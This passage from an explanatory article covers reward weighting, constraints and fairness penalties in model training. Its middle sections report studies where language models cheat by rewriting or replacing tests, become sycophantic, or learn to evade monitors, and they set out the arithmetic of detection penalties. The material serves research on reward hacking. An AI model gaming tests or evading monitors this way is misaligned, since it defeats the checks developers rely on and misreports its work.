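| 4 | 1.05 | Refuse everything | 10 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Answer everything | 0 | +0.20 |

After step 5, λ is back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. Safety averages exactly 4 over the five steps, but the developer has to release the policy from one step, and each of those policies is an extreme.

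Real training changes the policy gradually, but the policy can still swing in the same way. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging over several runs made learning look stable.

Fixing λ at its ideal value doesn't help either. The paper calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy". At λ = 1, the two extremes and all mixtures of them score 6, so training could settle on answering everything, which breaks the limit. Developers also can't average the policies from different steps when the policy is a neural network, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour.

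*ReLOAD* damps the swings by replacing each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which partly anticipates the next change. Both the policy and the multiplier updates need this change, and the final policy then provably converges under the theory's simplifying assumptions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the approach to RLHF with minimum scores for secondary goals.

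### Stopping each reward at its useful limit

Constraints can also stop a reward from rising past the point where it is useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* with GPT-2, which was already an old model when they first posted the work in 2023. They used two rewards to train it to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording of its reply matched the original reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To estimate true quality, they averaged other automatic text measures.

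As training raised either reward, quality rose and then fell. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues call the reward's value where quality peaks its proxy point. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of target values for the two rewards differed from the proxy points found separately.

Their most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to hit its proxy point. Each reward's multiplier could become negative, so training could push a reward back down when it overshot its target. This did better than fixed weights chosen from ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. But when the targets were 10% too low, quality levelled off at a lower value, and when they were 10% too high, the model over-optimised the rewards. Finding the targets also requires some access to the true measure of quality.

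Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the approach on a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. The constraints held the proxy reward near its target, but the true reward, represented by a stronger reward model, kept changing. Answers with the same proxy score can differ in quality, so limiting the score does not determine how good the model's answers are. Dai and colleagues link this to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the stronger model on about 76% of comparisons between familiar answers but only 58% between unfamiliar ones. They were promoting a rival method, which steers the model away from unfamiliar answers.

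### Limits on average harm

Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses a multiplier to maximise helpfulness while trying to keep average harm below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that this gives no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and offers a version with such a guarantee. A later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

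Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the limit is broken. For the three policies, the objective would be

helpfulness − λ × max(4 − safety, 0).

The careful policy incurs no penalty and scores 4, refusing everything scores 0, and answering everything scores 10 − 4λ. The careful policy therefore beats both extremes whenever λ is above 1.5, which no plain weighted sum could achieve. Safety above the limit adds nothing to the score, so refusing everything loses its advantage.

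The 60–40 mixture can still score highest. Pandit and colleagues apply their penalty to average harm, and the mixture meets the limit on average, so it incurs no penalty and scores 6. They chose the average because enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle. With λ = 2, applying the penalty to each response separately would cut the mixture's score to 1.2.

They also prove how large λ must be to keep average violations small. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 10, a weight of 1,000 keeps the average violation to at most 0.01 points. In practice they use a moderate weight and rely on tests. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, but the researchers had also replaced the harm model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The old harm model reacted to alarming words. It gave an unsafe score to a response that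 refused to help someone get into government databases, apparently because the refusal included the words "dangerous and unethical" to describe the method.

### Rescaling before or after adding

A reward's influence on the total depends on its units as well as its weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, warns that when developers add rewards together before normalising, the reward that varies most can dominate the total. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, normalises this way when given a sum of rewards.

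GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also erase differences. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the better answer exactly the same advantage in both cases. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer that passes both tests gets twice the advantage of one that passes a single test. (A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps that ratio.)

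A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When the division by the standard deviation was dropped, as in Dr. GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

Normalising each reward separately has a drawback when one of them is an offset. In the example with four made-up answers, the good short answer has a true quality of 2 and the poor long one has a true quality of 0, but padding raises the poor one's proxy reward to 3. Suppose developers find the perfect offset, a penalty of 3 points for the padded answer.

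| | Good, short | Poor, long |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 2 | 3 |
| Offset | 0 | −3 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 |
| Sum, then normalised | +1 | −1 |
| Proxy reward, normalised | −1 | +1 |
| Offset, normalised | +1 | −1 |
| Normalised, then summed | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rewards before normalising recovers the answers' true qualities, and the good answer stays ahead after normalisation. Normalising each reward first puts the 1-point lead and the 3-point penalty on the same scale, so the two answers tie. Equal scaling is useful when each reward is for something developers want, but it prevents a correctly sized offset from cancelling the unwanted term.

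Changing the weights may not change a model's priorities much either. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was easier, and models learned it first, often becoming less accurate as they did. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over, but cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

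Giving the length reward only for correct answers, which resembles Verma's fix for the search model, worked better. On AIME competition problems, the change raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training. Adjusting the length reward's weight also had more predictable effects after the change.

### Putting one goal strictly first

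Another alternative is to rank the goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that under a strict priority (lexicographic) ordering, even the smallest gain on the first goal outweighs any gain on the second. In the three-policy example, putting safety first selects refusing everything, because a safety score of 10 beats one of 4 and helpfulness is not considered. Strict priority is useful only when several policies can tie for best on the top goal, so that the lower goals decide between them.

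Such ties are easy to reach in Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. An agent gets the maximum score on the first utility by waiting for human approval before it acts, whatever action it proposes. The lower-ranked utilities cover, in order, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

Nayebi builds this ordering as a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights. The sum can imitate a strict ordering because the task reward is bounded. If the task reward lies between −10 and 10, an agent could gain at most 20 points on the task by breaking a rule. If the mildest irreversible action lowers the caution utility by 0.1 points, that action is never worth taking when the weight on caution is more than 200 times the task's. If it lowers the caution utility by only 0.01, the weight must be more than 2,000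 times the task's. With an unbounded task reward, no finite weight would be enough.

This guarantee covers a single decision. Over many rounds, an agent might accept a safety loss now for larger rewards later. The theorem for that case therefore requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward available in one round, where γ is the discount factor. One of the margins is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while the largest reward is more than four times that weight, because three other weights are bigger. The condition can therefore hold only when γ is below 1/9, meaning the agent values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Scaling up all the weights does not help, because it raises the margins and the largest reward by the same factor.

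### Why developers still add rewards

Most goals trade off against each other. Few people would want a chatbot to become useless for a very slight gain in safety, but a strict ordering with safety first would require that. A weighted sum can express how much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth. Even a flawed reward may carry information that developers need. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *SURF* (2026) accepts weighted sums as a practical tool and aims to choose weights that spread the solutions evenly along the trade-off curve.

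Constraints require such judgements too, because someone has to choose the thresholds. In the three-policy example, raising the safety limit from 4 to 5 rules out the careful policy and, without randomness, leaves only the policy of refusing everything. Someone also has to decide what the limit measures. Pandit and colleagues label as unsafe any response that could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's stated purpose, and leave judgements about intent to future work.

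After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. These checks apply at launch, so training can still trade candour for approval, and the tests have to catch any model that becomes sycophantic as a result.

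## Does penalising cheating remove the reason to cheat?

OpenAI runs its new tests after training, when a model may already be sycophantic. Developers can also look for bad behaviour during training and reduce the reward when they find it. Much of the research on this concerns programming tasks with automatic tests, which a model can pass without solving the task if it can edit them. The reward for a dishonest pass is the unwanted term, and the penalty for getting caught is the offsetting term.

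### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a pass is worth R points, however the model gets it. Cheating always produces a pass, and honest work produces one with probability p. A monitor catches a cheat with probability d and subtracts a penalty P. Honest work then earns pR on average and cheating earns R − dP, so cheating stops paying only when

dP > R(1 − p).

The left side is what the model expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it gains by cheating instead of trying. Exact cancellation requires the offsetting term to match the original, but here any penalty above the threshold makes the expected loss larger than the gain. The table gives the threshold when a pass is worth 3 points.

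| Honest success rate p | Gain from cheating | Penalty needed, d = 0.9 | Penalty needed, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 2.67 | 4.8 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.33 | 6.0 |

Harder problems need larger penalties. With d = 0.9, a penalty of 2 points gives cheating a lower expected reward than an honest attempt on problems the model solves half the time, but a higher one on problems it solves one time in five. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so training can still reward cheating on the hardest problems even if the penalty is large enough on average.

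Economists have applied this reasoning to people since Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. A $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100. Since only this expected cost matters, a heavy fine seems able to make up for a small police force. Similarly, a 30-point penalty should deter as well when a monitor catches 10% of cheats as a 3-point penalty does when it catches them all.

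### False alarms

Heavy penalties have a cost if the monitor sometimes flags honest work. If it does so with probability f, honest work earns pR − fP, and the condition becomes

(d − f)P > R(1 − p).

A monitor that guesses at random has d = f, so no penalty is large enough.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. Passing the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. In some runs, a simulated monitor was right 90% of the time, erred at random, and subtracted 3 points from each answer it flagged. Cheating was therefore worth an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. When cheating rose sharply in these experiments, the model was solving about 35% of the problems, so an honest attempt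 was worth an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. Wong and colleagues report that the outcomes with simulated monitors fitted these expected values. At the model's initial success rate of 20%, an honest attempt would also have been worth 0.8 points.

The penalty also has an upper limit, because a model can give up and submit an answer that neither solves the problem nor looks like cheating. If the monitor never flags such answers, honest work beats giving up only when pR > fP. The next table gives both limits for R = 3, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

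| Honest success rate p | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 15 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 6 |
| 10% | 3.38 | 3 |

In the last row, honest work is not the best choice at any penalty. A penalty can make it the best choice only when p is greater than f/d, which is about 11% here.

Wong and colleagues found both limits with realistic monitors. Light penalties, and penalties that the monitor rarely applied, did not reduce cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it in more runs. But when the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a pass, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Models trained against a detector can also learn to evade it, so the detection rate measured before training may fall.

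Strong penalties can still greatly reduce cheating. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests a detector of cheating in generated code. When training had no penalty, 82–91% of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, 1.5% were, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 30.8%. The quality of the detector made a large difference. In longer training with a lighter penalty, cheating fell to zero with the paper's detector but was 50.9% with a rival detector fitted to the same labels. At half that penalty weight, the rival did better.

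### When honest work pays too little

Under the deterrence condition, raising p should also discourage cheating, even if the penalty stays the same. Wong and colleagues compared two problem sets of equal size. The model initially solved the hard problems 20% of the time and the easy ones 49% of the time. With no monitor, all the runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on the easy problems. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some cheating, not just delayed it.

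Cheating still had the higher expected reward on the easy problems, though. At the start, an honest attempt earned about 0.5 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.97 points on average, and a cheat earned 3.5. The condition identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, but training doesn't always reach that policy. If a model often succeeds honestly, training can reinforce honest work before the model has cheated often enough to learn that cheating earns more reward.

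Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the effect of scarce honest rewards more directly. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but their code usually failed the tests they wrote. After about ten training steps, the models turned to honest attempts, which rarely succeeded on medium and hard problems. Around step 25 they went back to cheating, this time successfully, and it became their main strategy for the rest of training.

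On easier problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. Because the problems stayed the same, this is better evidence than the comparison between easy and hard sets that the models returned to cheating because they got too little reward for honest answers.

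### Fixed and proportional deductions

Wu and Tang also compared two penalties based on a score for how strongly the model's internal activity resembled shortcut-taking. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the average for the same problem. For answers above the average, one penalty subtracts 2z from the reward, whatever the reward is. The other multiplies the reward by 1 − 2σ(z), where σ(z) rises from 0.5 at the average towards 1. At z = 1, the rewards are as follows.

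| Answer | Original reward | Fixed deduction | Proportional deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat that passes | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Honest failure, wrongly flagged | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Honest failure, not flagged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fixed deduction takes the same amount from the cheat as from the wrongly flagged honest attempt. The cheat still has the highest reward after the fixed deduction, but it has the lowest after the proportional one.

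After training without a penalty, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance. The fixed deduction reduced this to 64.8% and the proportional one to 24.9%. Wu and Tang then took away access to the tests to measure how many problems the model could solve without cheating. It solved 1.2% after training without a penalty, 4.2% with the fixed deduction and 12.0% with the proportional one. A version trained without the loophole solved 15.2%. Making the fixed deduction 2.5 times as large lowered accuracy, which Wu and Tang attribute to its growing effect on honest answers.

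The comparison isn't entirely fair to the fixed deduction, because at z = 1 it takes 2 points from the cheat while the proportional one takes 5.1. The proportional method also did badly when it was too weak. With 1 − σ(z) as the multiplier, a flagged cheat kept up to half of its reward, and the model cheated 84.0% of the time. Doubling the strength turned the reward for a flagged cheat into a loss, and the rate fell to 24.9%. A simpler penalty, which used another language model to judge whether an answer was cheating, reduced the rate to 31.6%.

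### The nearest unblocked strategy

The discussion so far has assumed a single detection rate for all cheating. In practice there may be many ways to cheat, and a penalty has to define which ones it covers. According to the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument, blocking one way to cheat will often lead the system to a very similar one. The system chose the blocked behaviour because it scored highly, and close variants probably score nearly as highly, so the best remaining option may be a variant just outside the penalty's definition.

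For example, suppose honest work is worth 6 points, one cheat is worth 10 and a slight variation on it is worth 9.9. If the penalty covers only the first cheat, the system can switch to the variant and lose only 0.1 points. A heavier penalty can't make up for the failure to detect the variant, because the variant's expected penalty is 0 × P, which is zero however large P is.

The argument applies when a system searches for whatever scores well and has too many options for anyone to list. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because if a program loses points for playing in the centre, its designers can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is another way of playing in the centre.

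In the early 1980s, the rules of a naval wargame required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, generated a plan to use warships as the tenders, so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make the swap slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have a ship sink itself when damaged, so that it would not slow down the rest of the fleet.

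Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, suggested that a system could learn from the patches added to correct it. Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a rule against breaking white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They add a rule about blue vases, and it breaks a red one. The robot could treat these rules as examples and work out that it shouldn't break vases, rather than obeying each rule separately. It already has to generalise somewhat, since even the first rule must cover white vases in every room and in any light. Armstrong hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let a system infer restrictions nobody had written down, but left open whether it might learn to manipulate people instead.

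One reader of the proposal thought ordinary machine learning would help, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule that depends on colour. Armstrong agreed that this works when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. But if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the rewards may be that they come from the button, and a system that learned this would act to get the button pressed.

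### Penalties that keep being renewed

If penalising one bad habit leads to another, developers can keep adding penalties as new habits appear. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes training against a fixed evaluator from "co-adaptation", in which people or programs repair the evaluator and training responds to the repair. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) presents a co-adaptation system called Dynalize.

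Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores from the reward model. It looks for bad patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. A penalty stays on the list until the sampled answers stop triggering it.

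Baldo and colleagues tried this on two tasks that no program can mark as right or wrong. In one, the model wrote a counsellor's replies to patients, and the reward model had been trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories. They approximated true quality with separate benchmarks, scored by a language model, that rate counselling from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

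| Task and training | Reward-model score near the end | Best quality | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the penalties, the reward-model score was lower, and both peak quality and quality at the end were higher. Quality still fell slightly from its peak, so some over-optimisation remained. The model that wrote the penalties also did the scoring, but two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large.

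Without penalties, the bad habits became very common. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize identified, with an average of more than four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but some of the most common ones, such as asking several questions at once, persisted at low rates until the end.

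The counselling penalties look much like a record of nearest unblocked strategies. At step 25, Dynalize began penalising replies that padded a suggested activity with scientific explanation. It added penalties at step 57 for explaining the clinical reasons for an exercise, at step 102 for unrequested lectures about symptoms, at step 162 for explaining how a technique works, and at step 177 for long explanations before a proposal. The policy may have kept moving to a form of lecturing that the existing penalties missed. Or the penalty writer may have kept describing the same habit in new words, although a separate check was supposed to reject duplicates.

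Baldo and colleagues did not compare Dynalize with a fixed list of penalties, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from renewing the list. But training kept producing habits that the earlier penalties had not stopped, and a list frozen at step 25 would have contained only three of the 20 counselling penalties.

### Repairing the reward model once

Baldo and colleagues also used the list to try to repair the reward model itself. They paired good replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one. They added the resulting 15,000 or so comparisons to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%.

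They then trained a counselling model on the repaired reward model without penalties. Quality rose and then fell, as before, while the reward-model score kept climbing. They ran Dynalize with the repaired reward model and found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones. The new ones included replies as short as "Night.", perhaps because so many of the corrections had been aimed at long-winded replies. The list again included asking several questions at once and restating what the patient had just said, so the retraining had not fully removed even the flaws it targeted.

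Even with the repaired reward model, quality was higher with penalties than without. In this case, penalties that developers kept updating worked better than a single repair to the reward model. The repair used examples of flaws that one policy had exploited, and the next policy could exploit others. This was a single test on one task, and more rounds of retraining might have done better. Dynalize can only penalise a habit after the model has begun to show it, and it needs a judge to check every answer.

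### Filtering out the first examples

A different kind of repair worked much better in Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Countdown-Code*. The model solves an arithmetic puzzle by combining some numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The training reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the sum is right and uses the original numbers, which a program can check exactly.

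Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues trained their models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these turned out to be cheats. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but it ended up cheating on more than 96% of puzzles when it was trained on these solutions first.

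Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Cheating on this task always involves changing a file, so comparing the files before and after would catch every case. With d = 1 and R = 1, the deterrence condition becomes p > 1 − P. The model therefore has to solve more than 75% of puzzles under the lightest penalty, and more than 25% under the heaviest, for honest attempts to have a higher expected reward than cheating. All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, heavier ones worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter wording drove the true reward to zero.

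The formula predicts some cheating, because cheating that was caught still earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points, while a failed honest attempt earned nothing. On a puzzle the model had no chance of solving, cheating therefore scored higher than an honest attempt at every penalty tested.

The penalties also reduced a kind of cheating they did not directly cover. On two other programming benchmarks, models cheated by writing the expected answers into their code, without touching the tests. As the penalty on the puzzles increased, the share of passing answers that were produced this way fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on the other. This gives some support to Armstrong's hope that a system can learn more from a patch than its literal content. But the rate on the first benchmark was only 3% before any of this training, so the penalty removed most, but not all, of the increase.

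Removing the cheats from o4-mini's examples worked better than any penalty. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in the comparison. The incentive to cheat was unchanged, since a cheat still earned a full point with no penalty. But the model lacked the habit of cheating, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model at least occasionally tries.

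This repair required telling cheats from honest solutions with certainty. A program can do that for arithmetic, and it only has to check the examples once. No comparable check exists for a counsellor's replies. The filter also can't stop a model from discovering cheating for itself. Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat without seeing any of o4-mini's examples.

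## Do fairness penalties remove discrimination?

A program can check one puzzle at a time for cheating. Discrimination is harder to spot case by case, because any single refused loan may have an innocent explanation, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many decisions across groups. Fairness penalties build that comparison into training. The standard form, written as a loss to minimise, is

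prediction loss + λ × gap,

where the prediction loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, the gap measures how differently the model treats two groups, and λ is the penalty weight.

### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose a lender's model decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women, with these invented results.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Of those, approved | 54 | 30 |
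| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 60 |
| Of those, approved | 6 | 6 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 60% | 36% |
| Share of good applicants refused | 10% | 25% |

The selection rates (the shares approved) are 60% and 36%, a gap of 24 percentage points. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal. Among applicants who would repay, the model wrongly refuses 25% of women and 10% of men, so its false-negative rates differ by 15 points. Equality of opportunity requires the false-negative rates to be equal.

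These two standards can conflict. A perfect model would approve exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay. Its error gap would be zero, but a selection-rate penalty would still penalize its 20-point selection gap. To close that gap by approving 50 men and 50 women, the lender would have to refuse 10 of the 60 men who would repay (17%) and approve 10 women who would not.

### Gaps that close only in training

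A neural network with enough parameters can memorise its training data and make no errors on it. Both groups then have a training error rate of zero, so a penalty on the gap between their error rates is also zero, however large λ is. On new data, the model may still make many more mistakes about one group than the other, so the penalty can hide the gap without removing it.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues found this in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) with MinDiff, a fairness penalty in the toolkit for Google's TensorFlow library. MinDiff measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two groups, using only cases where the right answer is yes. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, as did one of the length corrections.

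They trained networks to tell whether the person in a celebrity photo was blond. About 15% of the 162,770 training photos showed blond people, and only 6% of those, roughly 1,500 photos, showed men. The networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. The table gives this gap in false-negative rates on test photos, in percentage points. Width is the number of channels in the network's first block.

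| Network | Can fit its training data perfectly | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| Width 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| Width 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| Width 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

The penalty clearly helped only the smallest of these networks, but it also raised that network's overall error from 4.7% to 5.5%. The benefit did not always shrink as width grew, since the width-9 network gained no more than the width-19 one. But the training curves fit the explanation. In a large network, the prediction loss and the gap on the training photos both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps and stayed there.

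The remedies that helped either prevent the training loss from reaching zero or delay it. Early stopping ends training once the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Flooding replaces the prediction loss L with |L − b| + b, so training pushes the loss back up whenever it falls below b.

To compare models fairly, Veldanda and colleagues set separate cut-offs for men and women until the gap was at most 10 points, then measured overall error. The largest network had an error of 5.76% without MinDiff and 6.07% with it. Adding early stopping to MinDiff reduced the error to 4.70%, and adding flooding instead reduced it to 4.67%. That comparison had no runs with early stopping or flooding alone, so those methods may account for some of the improvement that seems to come from the penalty. On a second set of images, early stopping and weight decay helped, but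 flooding barely did.

A year earlier, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tried several penalties on a network trained to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. The paper measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The table gives the average gap in AUC between men and women.

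| Penalty on | Training images | Held-out images | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a model less fair on new data. But the test set had only 234 images, so the gaps between groups measured on it are noisy. On the roughly 45,000 held-out images, the gap was small with or without a penalty. The evidence that the penalties did little good is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

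Their face-recognition results are more worrying. They trained the network to separate different women's faces more widely, instead of adding a penalty. On new photos of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4. On photos of people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%.

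These networks are old and fairly small. A model that sees each training example only once may never fit its data perfectly, in which case an error penalty stays active. The failure matters most for classifiers that train repeatedly on a modest number of examples, as many in medicine and lending do.

### Selection-rate penalties overfit too

A penalty on gaps in selection rates still applies when a model fits its training data perfectly, because the model reproduces any gap in that data. But a network can equalise its average predictions across groups for the people in the training data without doing so for anyone else.

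Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*) compared fairness gaps in training and on new data using COMPAS, a set of criminal records that researchers use to test predictions of reoffending. The gap was larger on new data for every method they tried, especially when training data were scarce. With some penalties, the increase was twice as large as with ordinary training.

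They also proved an upper limit on the shortfall, which grows with

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each group. For 100 people split equally, this comes to 0.038. For a 90–10 split it is 0.094, because ten people give a poor estimate of how the model treats their group. The formula suggested a cheap remedy, which was to fill half of every training batch from each group.

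With 2,500 training records, balanced batches cut the gap between men and women on new data from 0.098 to 0.008 under the HSIC penalty and from 0.026 to 0.003 under DiffDP, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 under Prejudice Remover. With 250 records the gains were smaller, and the HSIC gap fell only from 0.101 to 0.059, so although balancing makes better use of the data, it can't make up for having too little.

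These figures are for the gap alone. A model that gave everyone the same score would have a gap of zero and be useless.

### Levelling down

The lender in the example could close its error gap by approving 36 of the 40 women who would repay, instead of 30, so that it refused 10% of good applicants in both groups. Or it could refuse nine more of the men who would repay, which would raise their refusal rate to 25%, the same as the women's. The penalty would be zero either way. Closing a gap by treating the better-off group worse is called levelling down.

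The prediction loss ought to discourage this, since it rises when the model makes more mistakes. But a heavy penalty can outweigh it. Take the version that penalises the difference between the groups' average losses, and suppose the groups are the same size. If B is the better-off group's loss and W is the worse-off group's, the objective is

(B + W)/2 + λ(W − B) = (½ + λ)W + (½ − λ)B.

When λ is above ½, B has a negative weight, so training can lower the objective by making worse predictions about the better-off group. Suppose B = 0.2, W = 0.6 and λ = 1. The objective is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Raising B to 0.6 lowers it to 0.6, although predictions improve for neither group. Lowering W to 0.2 would lower it to 0.2, but if that were easy, minimizing the prediction loss would probably have done it already.

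At λ = ½, B drops out and the objective is just W, the higher of the two groups' losses. Training on W alone is called max-min fairness. It never rewards harm to the better-off group, but it can still overfit. When Cherepanova and colleagues used it on photos of faces, the two groups' training losses converged, but the accuracy gap on new photos improved only slightly.

Levelling down also happened in their experiments. One method, of a kind the next section covers, penalised the face-recognition network for encoding a person's sex in its internal features. At the highest setting applied to images of men, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell for both groups, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women.

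A penalty can also move a disparity to groups it doesn't measure, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. The loss penalty narrowed the sex gap most for one lung condition, from 0.088 to 0.016, but widened the gaps between age groups. The age comparison is rough because there were so few test images. But the face network trained to separate women more widely showed a similar shift. Photos of dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of those it newly got wrong and 3.8% of those it newly got right.

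### Meta's housing advertisements

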